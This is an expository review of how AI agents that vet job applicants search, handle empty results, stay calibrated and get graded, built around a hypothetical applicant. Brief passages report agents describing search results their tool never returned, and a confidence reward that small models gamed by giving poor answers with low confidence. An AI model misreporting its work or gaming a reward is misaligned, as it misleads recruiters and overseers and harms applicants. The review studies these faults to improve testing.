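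*DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write software documentation, summarises two earlier studies of when models stop gathering information. SeekBench found that in 76.5% of cases, search agents answered before they had enough evidence. CaRT found that models may stop after a certain number of steps without checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

More recent models also differ in how they report an incomplete search. *MExAS* (2026) examined the final messages from 300 attempts at exhaustive searches of large document collections. Agents running on two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models said they might have missed something in 16 of 200 messages, while Claude Opus 5.5 said so in 72 of 100. One of the better OpenAI messages said that the agent had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. A statement like that is useful to a recruiter because it shows how much the agent left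 unread.

Chandradevan and colleagues tested what agents do when the answer isn't there. They took 557 questions that an agent could answer from a copy of Wikipedia, and ran each one with the relevant pages in place and again with them removed. With the pages removed, the right response was "unknown". Two small Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5, using a normal search tool, gave that response in only 24% of cases on average. Across all the agents, about 65% of the invented answers copied words from an irrelevant page.

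The researchers then changed the tool to return a short message when the answer was missing, saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The same three models now answered "unknown" in 84% of cases. A milder warning placed above the usual irrelevant pages had almost no effect, apparently because the models kept relying on those pages.

After the message, the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, answered "unknown" in only about 3% of cases and otherwise relied on memory, which gave them the right answer 39% of the time. That may be a fair strategy for questions about Wikipedia subjects, but it would be a bad one for Moreira, because a model is unlikely to have learned anything about her in training, and any facts it produces may belong to a namesake. In 72% of its wrong answers after such messages, Search-R1, a smaller agent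 trained with rewards for correct answers, described finding information that the tool had never returned.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found a different failure when it blocked every page that supported the right answer. All the models it tested did worse than they had with no search at all, apparently because the irrelevant results drew them away from answers they already knew. Agents can therefore trust their memory too much in one test and bad search results too much in another. They did not reliably treat an unhelpful search as a reason to stay uncertain in either test.

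A tool that detected its own misses would help, but it is hard to build. The message was reliable in the test by Chandradevan and colleagues because they had removed the pages themselves. The most sensitive realistic detector they tried, a language model that judged whether the pages contained an answer, caught 61% to 71% of the misses. It also refused on 28% to 36% of the questions that the pages could answer, and in vetting, each of those refusals could hide a real record.

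### Making an empty result mean more

The simplest improvement is for the search software to keep an automatic log. An earlier section listed what a report of an empty search should contain, but a model's own account of its search can be wrong, as Search-R1 shows. The software should therefore record every query, every page that opened or failed to open, and every result the agent discarded as being about someone else. The recruiter needs only a summary, which an auditor can check against the log.

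Acelas and colleagues saw the highest pass rates for European customers, perhaps because English-language results and the biomedical library cover them better. This finding gives some support to the earlier advice to search under every name and in every relevant language.

The agent also has to judge whether a source is complete enough for an absence to count as evidence, and *When Absence Is Evidence* shows that models often get this wrong. Even a complete source may cover too little. In one example, a full index of a conference's main track can't show that no paper at the conference had a certain phrase in its title, because the conference had other tracks.

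Models from three families often treated a partial source as if it covered the whole question, especially when the text did not explicitly say it was partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced these errors with the opposite one, answering "unknown" when the source was complete. When the models had to describe the question and the source separately, the mistakes usually began in the description of what the source covered.

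A developer could attach a note to each source stating whom it lists, which years and places it covers, and what it leaves out, so that the model doesn't have to work this out itself. For example, the note on a court website might read "civil judgments since 2012, no criminal cases". An agent checking whether someone has been convicted of theft would then know from the note that finding nothing on that website doesn't rule out a conviction.

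Asking the person who requested the search is often better than searching again. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with deliberately vague points that a simulated user could clarify. Agents that searched and then asked the user resolved 93.4% of the vague points, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed directly and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing.

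The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of asking, because the models chose when to ask and the simulated user always had a useful clue. Still, the gap appeared in every model compared. Confusion over which person or thing a question meant was also among the hardest kinds of vagueness to notice, because each candidate looks plausible and nothing on the page contradicts it. Prompting the models to watch for vague points helped them notice more, but raised the average share of fully correct answers only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

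A company therefore shouldn't wait for its agent to notice that several people are named Daniela Moreira. It can ask Moreira for her earlier names, the towns where she has worked and, where the law allows, her date of birth. It can also make the agent stop if these details are missing. The agent should use them only to tell her apart from other people.

### When to stop

Judging when an agent has searched enough is harder. For someone with a fuller record, the company can estimate how many pages exist with a method ecologists use to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish are in the next. Suppose one search finds 8 pages about Victor Lind, a second search through a different engine finds 6, and 4 pages appear in both. The estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4, or 12. The two searches found 10 different pages between them, so about two are still missing.

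The method assumes that the searches are independent, and it doesn't work for a thin record. If both searches find only Moreira's staff page, the estimate is 1 × 1 ÷ 1, or one page, no matter how many pages both missed. If both find nothing, the method gives no estimate.

For someone like Moreira, the company has to set the stopping rule before the search. It could list the sources, names and languages that suit the job, and let the agent stop once it has tried them all and its last few queries have found no new pages about her. If the agent runs out of time or can't open a source, it should report that the search is unfinished. Even a completed search doesn't prove that nothing exists, because the right source may not have been on the list. To learn how often that happens, the company needs to test the agent on people whose records it already knows.

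### A test with known answers

In such a test, researchers decide in advance which records exist and then count how many the agent finds. Chandradevan and colleagues' design is a good starting point because it changes only whether the answer is there. Their search tool always returned the same number of pages, so the agent couldn't tell from a shorter list of results that the answer had been removed.

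A version for vetting could use 400 invented people in a closed copy of part of the web. The copy should be closed because a fake court judgment on the open web could harm a real person with the same name. Most of the 400 would have one or two ordinary traces, such as a staff page or a race result. Half would also have one record that matters, and the researchers would hide some of these records under an earlier surname, in another language or in a scanned file. Some of the others would share a name with a convicted fraudster.

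The researchers could then directly measure search sensitivity and the share of innocent people to whom the agent attributes a namesake's record. If the agent found 120 of the 200 planted records, its sensitivity would be 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. They should also run each case with the record removed and compare the two reports. If the agent writes "no concerns found" with equal confidence when it has missed a record and when there was none to find, the recruiter can't use that confidence to judge whether a record exists.

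An invented web may be tidier than the real one, so the researchers should also test the vetting agent on volunteers whose official records they can obtain. These should include a group like the one in the New Jersey study of background checks and people whose certificates show no convictions. The test would show how many real convictions the agent finds on the open web. The result would apply only where courts and newspapers publish about as much as they do in New Jersey.

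The company should get separate figures for each kind of record and each way of hiding it. An agent might find 90% of judgments under a person's current name and 20% of those under an earlier one. The recruiter would then know to ask Moreira about earlier names before drawing any conclusion from an empty search.

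## Whether language models stay uncertain when evidence is thin

Suppose an agent has searched as well as it can and found only Daniela Moreira's staff page. The model that writes the report should treat most of her career as unknown, but it might invent plausible details or count the missing information against her. Almost nobody has tested vetting agents for these errors, so most of the evidence comes from question answering, fact-checking and the labelling of short texts.

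### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

A language model is trained to continue text, and a sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" normally ends with a sport. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku this opening without the usual chat format. The model had no information about anyone with that name, but it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replied with an apology and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

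The researchers traced the chat reply to "features" inside the model, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens it. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress this group, so the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated those features for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

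In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar in smaller open models. They asked Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and separated the ones it could recall facts about from the ones it got entirely wrong. They then looked for features in the model that were active for only one group. The best of these distinguished the groups for all four kinds of subject. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

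Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the smallest model refuse almost every question, even one about a famous player. Removing the feature from the model's weights made the model refuse much less often. Both effects were weaker in the two larger models.

These experiments show that a model can detect when it lacks information about a person, and that this affects its answer. They don't show how reliably this happens. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Much more capable models have since replaced all those tested, and the newer ones may work differently.

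### How a half-familiar name leads to invention

Language models seem to decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar, so a familiar name can prompt an answer even when the model lacks one. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model responded that it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features that suppress "can't answer". When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model also declined to answer about Karpathy.

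Moreira could have the same problem if she shares her name with a minor celebrity. The name might be familiar enough to suppress the model's caution, even though the model has no information about Moreira the bookkeeper.

*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) comes close to testing whether language models stay uncertain when evidence is thin. Wang and Song wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave each person either the name of one of 995 public figures or a control name, such as an invented one. Three commercial models had to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone, or answer "cannot determine".

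No model ever chose a famous person's details when the text contradicted them, for instance by describing someone with a film star's name as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. But when the text mentioned only that the person had joined a choir, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for an invented name. The differences were 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country.

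People with thin records are therefore the most exposed to this error. A sentence about Moreira's real job would probably stop a model from assigning Moreira a namesake's job, but for many people an agent has no such sentence. The error is also hard to catch, because 98.6% of the unsupported labels were true of the famous person and would seem correct to a reviewer who looked up the name.

Wang and Song also asked the models to rate applicants for leadership on a scale from 1 to 10. When the profile listed only hobbies, a famous name raised the score by 0.22 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both effects are small. A notorious namesake might lower the score, but an average over all the names could hide that.

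### What a name gives away by itself

A model can also be right about an ordinary person without knowing anything about them. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested eight models on 50 kinds of personal detail, using the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented names. They told each model to complete the last word of sentences such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". They varied the wording and the opening letters, then measured how consistently the model settled on one answer.

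Most models gave much more consistent answers about famous people than about invented ones, but their consistent answers could be wrong. For example, when the missing word was the hand a person writes with, many models kept answering "ambidextrous".

In a second study, 303 residents of the European Union entered their own names, chose which details to test and judged GPT-4o's guesses.

| Detail | Share of guesses that were right |
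|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% |
| Native language | 77% |
| Eye colour | 72% |
| Employer | 14% (1 of 7) |
| Occupation | 7% (2 of 30) |
| Date of birth | 4% |

An employer would most like to confirm the details near the bottom of this table. Those near the top are often easy to guess from a name. Almost anyone would guess that Daniela Moreira is a woman who speaks Portuguese or Spanish. The model guessed correctly 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for the others. Rare names made little difference, although they should have helped if the model had memorised facts about these people.

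Staufer and Morehouse offer some evidence that GPT-4o was not purely guessing. It was often right about less common traits such as blue eyes, which it would have missed by always giving the most common answer. But they accept that the model may still have inferred these traits from names, since a Scandinavian surname makes blue eyes more likely. The prompts also included the first two letters of the true answer among random letter pairs, which may have helped the model. The researchers compared the results with those for an unnamed "this person", which should remove some of that help but perhaps not all of it.

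The test also gave GPT-4o no way to decline to answer, so it can't show what the model would include unprompted in a report. But it shows why a correct detail is poor evidence that an agent has found the right person. If a report on Moreira gets her sex and language right and then adds a job at a bank, the correct details give the recruiter no more reason to believe the claim about the job.

### When a little evidence is worse than none

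A model that knows nothing about a person may decline to answer, but it can become less cautious once it has a few pages to read. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers with and without retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without the documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%.

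Some of that fall is welcome, because the documents often held the answer. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions whose documents did not contain enough information. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Google's small Gemma model was wrong on 66.1% of these questions, compared with 10.2% when it had no documents. The questions with poor documents may have been harder than the rest, so the documents may not explain the whole increase.

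Those models are now outdated, but the pattern persists. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked a small Qwen model how confident it was in its answers, and looked only at questions it got wrong in every version of the test. On one set of these questions, its average confidence was 88% when it answered from memory, 90% when they told it to use a search tool, and 95% after training with the tool. The training also made it right far more often overall.

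A tool for running code had the opposite effect, making the model less confident in its wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because code often fails with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. A model may treat a search as sufficient checking, whatever the pages contain. Xuan and colleagues tested only small models, so the effect may not be as large in the ones companies now use.

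The best recent evidence on stronger models comes from the experiment in which Chandradevan and colleagues removed the pages that held the answer. With an ordinary search tool, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "unknown" to about 1% of these questions and gave a wrong answer to about half. This shows that the model will answer without support from the pages it has read. It doesn't show how often the model would invent facts about Moreira, because the model got many of the rest right from memory, which it could not do for her.

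### When "not mentioned" becomes "false"

Fact-checking programs face much the same choice as a vetting agent when evidence is missing, because both must decide between "refuted" and "not enough information". Moreira's CV claims that she worked at three firms, and the agent has evidence about only one. It should label the other two jobs "not enough information", since "refuted" would imply that she lied.

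*LLMpedia* (2026), a study of what models know about encyclopedia subjects, warns that a naive AI judge makes this mistake. Its prompt therefore allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim, and gives three worked examples. This rule is good for checking a bookkeeper's past jobs but too strict for a complete source, such as the register of chartered accountants, so the agent also needs the note on each source's coverage suggested earlier.

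Benchmark results suggest that "not enough information" is one of the hardest labels to get right. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares several systems on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a system called Sanctuary scored 0.83 on refuted claims and 0.73 on supported ones, but only 0.19 on claims without enough evidence. Random guessing scored 0.13 on those claims, and a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.26, higher than any of the language models.

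On informal and scientific claims, language models chose "not enough information" too readily more often than they treated missing evidence as disproof, so the second mistake explains only some of the low scores. The study also traces most failures to problems with how people had labelled the claims. If people disagree about when evidence is sufficient, a company can't expect a model to judge this as its recruiters would unless it gives the model examples from its own work.

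### Blank fields in job applications

The most direct test would have a model rate the same application twice, once complete and once with one field left blank, and compare the ratings. No published study appears to have done this with a vetting agent. The closest studies of hiring vary something other than whether a field is blank.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested six open models on CVs that gave the same qualifications but differed in wording, layout and polish. Even models that were good at picking the stronger candidate could change their decisions when only the presentation changed. An applicant's rating may therefore change for reasons unrelated to gaps in the CV, so a test of how models treat blank fields has to measure this variation first.

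*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses pairs of CVs in which one has an extra qualification. In one example, almost all the models ignored an added educational credential. In another, models did not prefer the candidate with an added soft skill in six of nine judgements. If models overlook a qualification that is present, they may also fail to notice when one is missing, which would make them more lenient towards gaps than the recruiters described earlier.

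*AbsenceBench* (2025) gives a reason to expect models to overlook missing evidence. Models did poorly at identifying text removed from a document, even when they were also given the original. The paper's explanation is that a model can attend to words on the page, but a gap contains no words. A placeholder such as "missing line" gives the model something to attend to.

How the software reports a gap may therefore greatly affect a model's rating. If it omits the line about social media, the model might never detect the gap. If it prints "Social media: none found", the model might lower its rating, because its training data probably includes plenty of advice that treats the phrase as a warning sign. Human recruiters did this in an experiment by Baker and colleagues, taking off 0.88 points for "no social media account found". It would be better to show the line to the recruiter and withhold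 it from the model that rates the applicant, because hiding it from both would keep the recruiter from learning what the agent had checked.

### Giving the model a way to say "undetermined"

The simplest remedy is to let the model decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o had the option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong, so about 69% of its answers were right. Its confidence in an earlier round without that option helped predict when it would abstain. GPT-4o's responses evidently carried some useful information about its uncertainty, which a form without an "undetermined" box would have hidden.

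The option to abstain is less useful if models don't take it when they should. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, cites evidence that models often fail to abstain when they are most uncertain.

Telling a model to abstain helps some models more than others. Chandradevan and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) telling it to answer "unknown" rather than guess. This raised Opus 5.5's "unknown" answers from about 1% to 21%, but most of the increase replaced answers that had been correct. Correct answers from memory fell from 41% to 26%, while wrong answers fell only from 51% to 47%.

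Claude Haiku 4.5 responded better when the instruction came from the search tool. It answered "unknown" to 57% of the questions when the tool reported no reliable results, and to 81% when the message also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". A prompt that works for one model may not work for its replacement.

Other instructions can undo the benefit. Wang and Song promised models a bonus for every specific label they gave instead of "cannot determine". This raised the rate at which a model borrowed a famous person's details by 12.4 percentage points. A threat to remove inaccurate annotators raised it by 8.7 points. Few companies would promise a model a bonus, but many might write "complete every field", which could have a similar effect.

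Two simple changes removed the borrowing altogether. One reminded the model that the person might share a name with a public figure and was not that figure. The other replaced the name with a placeholder before the model read the text. Both made the models worse at labelling gender, which matters little here because a recruiter shouldn't need that label. For vetting, the software could first identify which pages are about Moreira, then hide her name from the model that draws conclusions. But if it had already attributed a namesake's conviction to her, hiding her name would not correct the mistake.

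### Separating the evidence from the verdict

When a language model writes an explanation and a verdict together, it can produce a plausible account that goes beyond the evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system that separates the two tasks. The system records each verified statement in a ledger, ordinary code takes the verdict and citations from that ledger, and a language model writes only the explanation. In a vetting report, this would prevent the model from turning "two jobs unconfirmed" into "possible concealment" in the verdict, though it might still do so in the explanation.

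*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which concerns scientific claims, uses numbers for this purpose. It breaks a claim into conditions and scores the evidence for and against each one from 0 to 1:

> margin = support − contradiction
>
> confidence = the largest margin among the critical conditions, ignoring plus and minus signs

The system abstains if its confidence is below a chosen threshold. Suppose the three jobs on Moreira's CV are the critical conditions. The staff page supports one job at 0.9, and the agent has found nothing about the other two, so their margins are 0. The confidence is still 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system would give a verdict on the whole CV after confirming only one of the three jobs.

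Taking the largest margin makes sense for finding a false claim, since one clear contradiction is enough. To confirm a CV, the company should use the smallest margin, which here is 0. It should also keep the two scores, because strong evidence on both sides gives a margin of 0, just as no evidence does, and a recruiter would want to ask different questions in each case.

Joren and colleagues tested a related method for deciding when a model should abstain. A separate model judged whether the documents held enough information to answer the question, and a simple formula combined that judgement with the answering model's own confidence. Among the questions the models answered, the share they got right rose by 2 to 10%. This modest gain would not make an unreliable agent safe to use alone.

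### Training that rewards accurate confidence

Training can do more than prompting, at least for small models. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which the right response was "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

Xuan and colleagues trained search agents to state their confidence with each answer, and rewarded both correct answers and accurate confidence. Their work also shows how a reasonable reward can go wrong. One version, which other researchers had proposed, was:

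> reward = C − (confidence − C)²

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Any answer given with no confidence earns 0, whether it is correct or not. A model can therefore avoid penalties by giving poor answers and reporting low confidence in them. On one test, the smallest model's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 61 percentage points to 3, but its accuracy also fell, from 35% to 21%.

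Xuan and colleagues then changed the reward so that any correct answer earned at least 1 and any wrong answer at most 0. The gap fell 68%, to 19 points, and accuracy rose slightly, to 37%. The first reward had reduced the gap more but lowered accuracy. A gap of 19 points is still large for a decision about someone's job.

This method would need another change for vetting. The training questions all had answers, so models were never rewarded for finding that a question had none. An agent trained this way might give Moreira an invented employer with 10% confidence, which is more honest than 90% but still shows a recruiter a false employer. The training set should include people for whom "undetermined" is the correct verdict, along with enough well-documented people that the agent can't succeed by always answering "undetermined".

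### An experiment on current models

Researchers could settle much of this with invented applicants and the models that companies now use. Each model would rate the same application several times, with only the line about an online search changed:

| What the line reports | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| An ordinary professional profile | Something mildly favourable |
| "Searched, nothing found" | A search came back empty |
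| "Not searched" | Nothing |
| No line at all | Nothing, and no sign of a gap |

Comparing an ordinary profile with "nothing found" could exaggerate the penalty for an empty search, as it probably did in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. Comparing "nothing found" with "not searched" is cleaner because neither applicant has a profile to show, so any difference in ratings comes from how the model interprets the empty search. If the application also states that most honest people in this job have no profile and that impostors are no more likely to lack one, the difference should be close to zero. A model that still rates the applicant lower is making an adverse inference that the facts don't support.

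The researchers should then add pages that mention the name but don't help assess the person, first one and then ten. If the model's verdict becomes firmer as pages are added, a little evidence is still worse than none. They should also repeat the test with a famous name, a name that nearly matches it and an invented name, and for jobs that leave more or less of a public record. Running each application many times would show how much the ratings vary by chance.

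This test doesn't require access to a model's internals or put a real applicant at risk, and a company could run it before each change of model. It would not show how the agent behaves after a long search of the live web, where it chooses its own pages and may have spent an hour collecting details about the wrong person.

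## How to test calibration and hedging about people with thin records

To compare agents, researchers have to mark the agents' reports, and they can make the same mistake as the agents when they design the marking scheme. If the scheme counts missing evidence against a person, an agent that wrongly suspects Daniela Moreira gets full marks.

### How existing tests turn "unknown" into "false"

*PeopleSearchBench*, the comparison of people-finding services described earlier, marks each person against the criteria in a request. A criterion gets 1 if web evidence fully satisfies it, 0.5 if the evidence partly satisfies it, and 0 if there is "no supporting or contradicting evidence". The person's score is the average across criteria.

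Suppose a recruiter asks for an accounts assistant with ten years' experience who lives in a certain city. The wholesaler's staff page supports Moreira's job title, but nothing online settles the other two criteria, so Moreira scores 0.33. An accounts assistant whose profile shows two years' experience and a home abroad would also score 0.33, because the scale gives a contradicted criterion the same mark as an unsettled one. The benchmark counts people as qualified only if they score at least 0.5, so it rejects both. A service can therefore improve its result by returning people with long public records instead of equally suitable people with short ones.

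The benchmark's own checks could not have revealed this problem. Two people reviewed 200 of the automated judgements and agreed with most of them, but they used the same three marks and the same web search tools. Lessie, the top-ranked service, stayed first under different thresholds, weights and judging models, but none of these variations added a mark for "unknown". Lessie's team helped write the benchmark, but the code and requests are public, so someone without a product in the comparison could repeat it.

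Tests of AI research reports often group claims that are contradicted with claims that only lack support. The grading prompt in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives −1 both to a sentence that its source contradicts and to one that its source never mentions. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) puts both under "Unsupport". *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) first labels claims as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, then merges the last two to compare fact-checking programs. This is reasonable for research reports, because both kinds of claim are faults in the report. In vetting, the same grouping counts missing evidence against the person.

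An automated grader can also miss evidence that exists. Huang and colleagues found that programs that compare claims with short search extracts often default to "unsupported" when the search fails. One of them, SAFE, recognised only 41% of the supported claims. A grader like that might mark a true sentence about Moreira as unsupported because it couldn't find her staff page.

Acelas and colleagues used the opposite rule in their DNA-screening study and let "nothing found" statements pass by default. That rule rewards a careless search as much as a careful one.

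A grader can avoid both mistakes by using a separate label for statements that can't be verified. *DailyReport* (2026) keeps "support", "conflict" and "unknown" apart, and marks a statement as unknown if its source is a "page not found" message. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) is similarly cautious about a claim that earlier researchers had not run a certain test. The abstracts of four related works didn't show everything those researchers had tried, so both the automated and the human assessment labelled the claim "unverifiable".

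Graders of vetting reports could check "the agent searched the commercial court's website on 3 November and found nothing" against the search log, but they could not use the log to confirm "Moreira has never been convicted". A test should therefore reward the statement about the search and not the claim about Moreira.

An agent might still try to raise its score by citing sources only for its safest claims. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) proposes a set of figures that prevents this. Suppose an agent makes ten claims about Moreira. It provides usable evidence for four, and that evidence fully supports three of them.

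- Claim support rate: 3 of 10, or 30%.
- Assessment coverage: 4 of 10, or 40%.
- Conditional support rate: 3 of 4, or 75%.

If an agent dropped the source for its one weak claim, the last figure would rise to 100%, the second would fall, and the first would stay at 30%. If a grader can't assess any claim, the conditional rate is "not estimable" rather than zero. This matters for people with thin records because a zero would suggest that the evidence had failed to support the claims.

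### Scoring a probability

Some agents give a probability as well as a verdict. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade such numbers in 1950, for weather forecasts:

> Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the person has the trait and 0 if not, so a lower score is better. Suppose that 3 of 100 applicants with thin records have invented part of their employment history. (The numbers in this and the following examples are invented, except where a source is named.)

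| What the agent says about each applicant | Total penalty for the 3 who invented something | Total penalty for the 97 who did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.92 | 3.88 | 0.058 |
| 3% | 2.82 | 0.09 | 0.029 |
| 0% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.030 |

If the true share is q and the agent says p about everyone, the score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is the penalty for a wrong estimate. It is zero only when p equals q, so an agent gets its best expected score by stating what it believes. The second part is 0.029 here, and the agent can't reduce it without learning something that distinguishes the applicants from one another.

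The last row of the table shows that an agent that gives everyone a 0% chance of having the trait scores almost as well as one that gives the correct 3%, because the two numbers are close. This weakness may not matter to a recruiter, but it should matter to a seller of dangerous DNA. The logarithmic score, another common measure, suits the seller better because it gives an infinite penalty to an agent that says 0% about someone who turns out to have the trait.

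### Why an average can hide the error

Suppose the pool also includes 900 well-documented applicants, of whom 27, again 3%, have invented something. The agent gives each well-documented applicant a 1.1% risk and still gives each of the 100 applicants with thin records 20%. Its average estimate for all 1,000 is 2.99%, and the true share is 3%. An auditor who compared only these two figures would pass the agent, although it overestimates the risk for people with thin records nearly sevenfold. The agent's overall Brier score, 0.032, is also only slightly worse than the 0.029 for an agent that gives everyone a 3% risk.

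Auditors usually go further and check all forecasts with similar probabilities together. That would reveal this agent's error, since only 3% of the people it rated at 20% have invented anything. But suppose it had also given 20% to another 100 well-documented applicants, 37 of whom had invented something. Of the 200 people rated at 20%, 40, or 20%, would have invented something, and the agent would look perfectly calibrated.

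Researchers should report results separately for people with thin and full records. They need to sort people by the records that exist, not the records the agent found. Otherwise, a well-documented person whose records the agent missed would end up in the thin group, and a failed search would look like a problem with judging thin records. Reporting results by job would also help.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect more errors about obscure people. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) proved a result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a well-calibrated model is trained only to imitate a large body of text, its error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but another person's may appear only in an obituary. The result concerns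 what a model remembers, so searching can help. Even so, a test that mixes famous and obscure people will hide the difference between them.

### The same person with fewer records

The cleanest way to test the effect of a thin record is to change only the record. Researchers could invent several hundred applicants and decide the facts about each one, including where they worked, why they left and whether they ever stole. They would write roughly a dozen records for each person, then make copies of each person's file with some records deleted. The agent would judge each copy in a fresh session so it couldn't remember a fuller one.

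Deleting records about a person can change the right estimate, even though the truth about them stays the same. Someone with three good references is a safer choice than the average applicant. If researchers delete those references at random, the estimated risk should rise towards the base rate but not above it.

| Records in the file | Right estimate | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 1% |
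| 6 | 2% | 7% |
| 2 | 3% | 20% |

The verdict shift per removed record is the change in the estimate divided by the number of records removed. In this example, the correct estimate rises by 2 percentage points over ten removals, or 0.2 points per record, while the agent's estimate rises by 1.9 points per record. The excess of 1.7 points per record measures how strongly the agent holds the missing records against the person.

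Researchers should also delete different kinds of record separately. Removing a bookkeeper's race results should barely change the agent's estimate of her honesty. If the agent becomes more suspicious, it is probably reacting to the shorter file. Removing a fraud conviction should make the agent less suspicious, because it can no longer know about the conviction.

Using invented people also lets researchers calculate the right estimate for every file with the odds form, because they wrote the rules that decide how many applicants are dishonest and which records each kind of person leaves. They can then compare the agent's number with that estimate directly. This removes much of the luck from the test, since one person turning out to be honest is little evidence of whether 3% or 20% was the better estimate.

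To make that comparison fair, the researchers have to tell the agent the base rate and how often honest and dishonest people lack each record. They should then repeat the test without this information. An agent that does well only when given these numbers can do the calculation but makes bad assumptions when it has to supply them itself, which it usually has to do in real work.

### When a missing entry should change the verdict

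If every absence in the test were meaningless, an agent could pass by ignoring all of them. The files should therefore include absences that do count. Suppose an applicant says he is a chartered accountant and has never faced professional discipline:

| Where his name is missing | What the source covers | Right verdict on that point |
|---|---|---|
| The professional body's register | Every current member | Concern |
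| The professional body's register | Only members who chose to be listed | Undetermined |
| The body's list of disciplinary findings | Every finding, under every name he has used | No concern |
| The body's list of disciplinary findings | Only findings from the past year | Undetermined |

The closest existing test is *When Absence Is Evidence*, which includes 2,500 pairs of items. Both items in a pair have the same question and the same visible facts, but in one the source is complete enough to justify the answer "no", and in the other the right answer is "unknown". A model earns credit for a pair only if it gets both items right, so a model that always answers "unknown" would get about half of the items right but earn no credit.

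The models scored much lower on pairs than on individual questions. When the prompt gave no rule for deciding, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 74% of the individual questions correctly but got both questions right in only 48% of pairs. Gemma 4, a small Google model, answered "no" to both questions in 98% of the pairs that compared a complete source with a partial one. Stronger models might do better, but a model's score on individual questions can't replace its score on pairs.

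Testing both kinds of source also shows how much a prompt that reduces one error increases the other. Telling a small Qwen model to prefer "unknown" when in doubt cut unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13%, but raised needless "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%. A test with only incomplete sources would have shown only the drop in unjustified "no" answers.

### Counting the mistakes separately

A vetting agent needs three verdicts, so researchers should publish a table of what it said against what it should have said. Here is one for 300 invented files:

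| Right verdict | Agent said "concern" | Agent said "no concern" | Agent said "undetermined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern (100 files) | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| No concern (100 files) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| Undetermined (100 files) | 35 | 25 | 40 |

The agent is right about 190 files, or 63%. Its main fault is in the bottom row, where it suspects 35 people and clears 25 without enough evidence for either. If a grader merged "undetermined" with "concern", as some of the tests above merge missing and contradicting evidence, accuracy would rise to 82% and the 35 unfounded suspicions would count as correct. Merging "undetermined" with "no concern" would raise accuracy to 77% and count the 25 unfounded clearances as correct.

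The verdict and the probability need separate marks, since an estimate of 3% for Moreira and a verdict of "undetermined" can both be right.

People may also disagree about the right verdict for a file, even when they know the truth about the person. Expert labels can be unreliable too. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. After three more rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable agents, they got 90.9% right.

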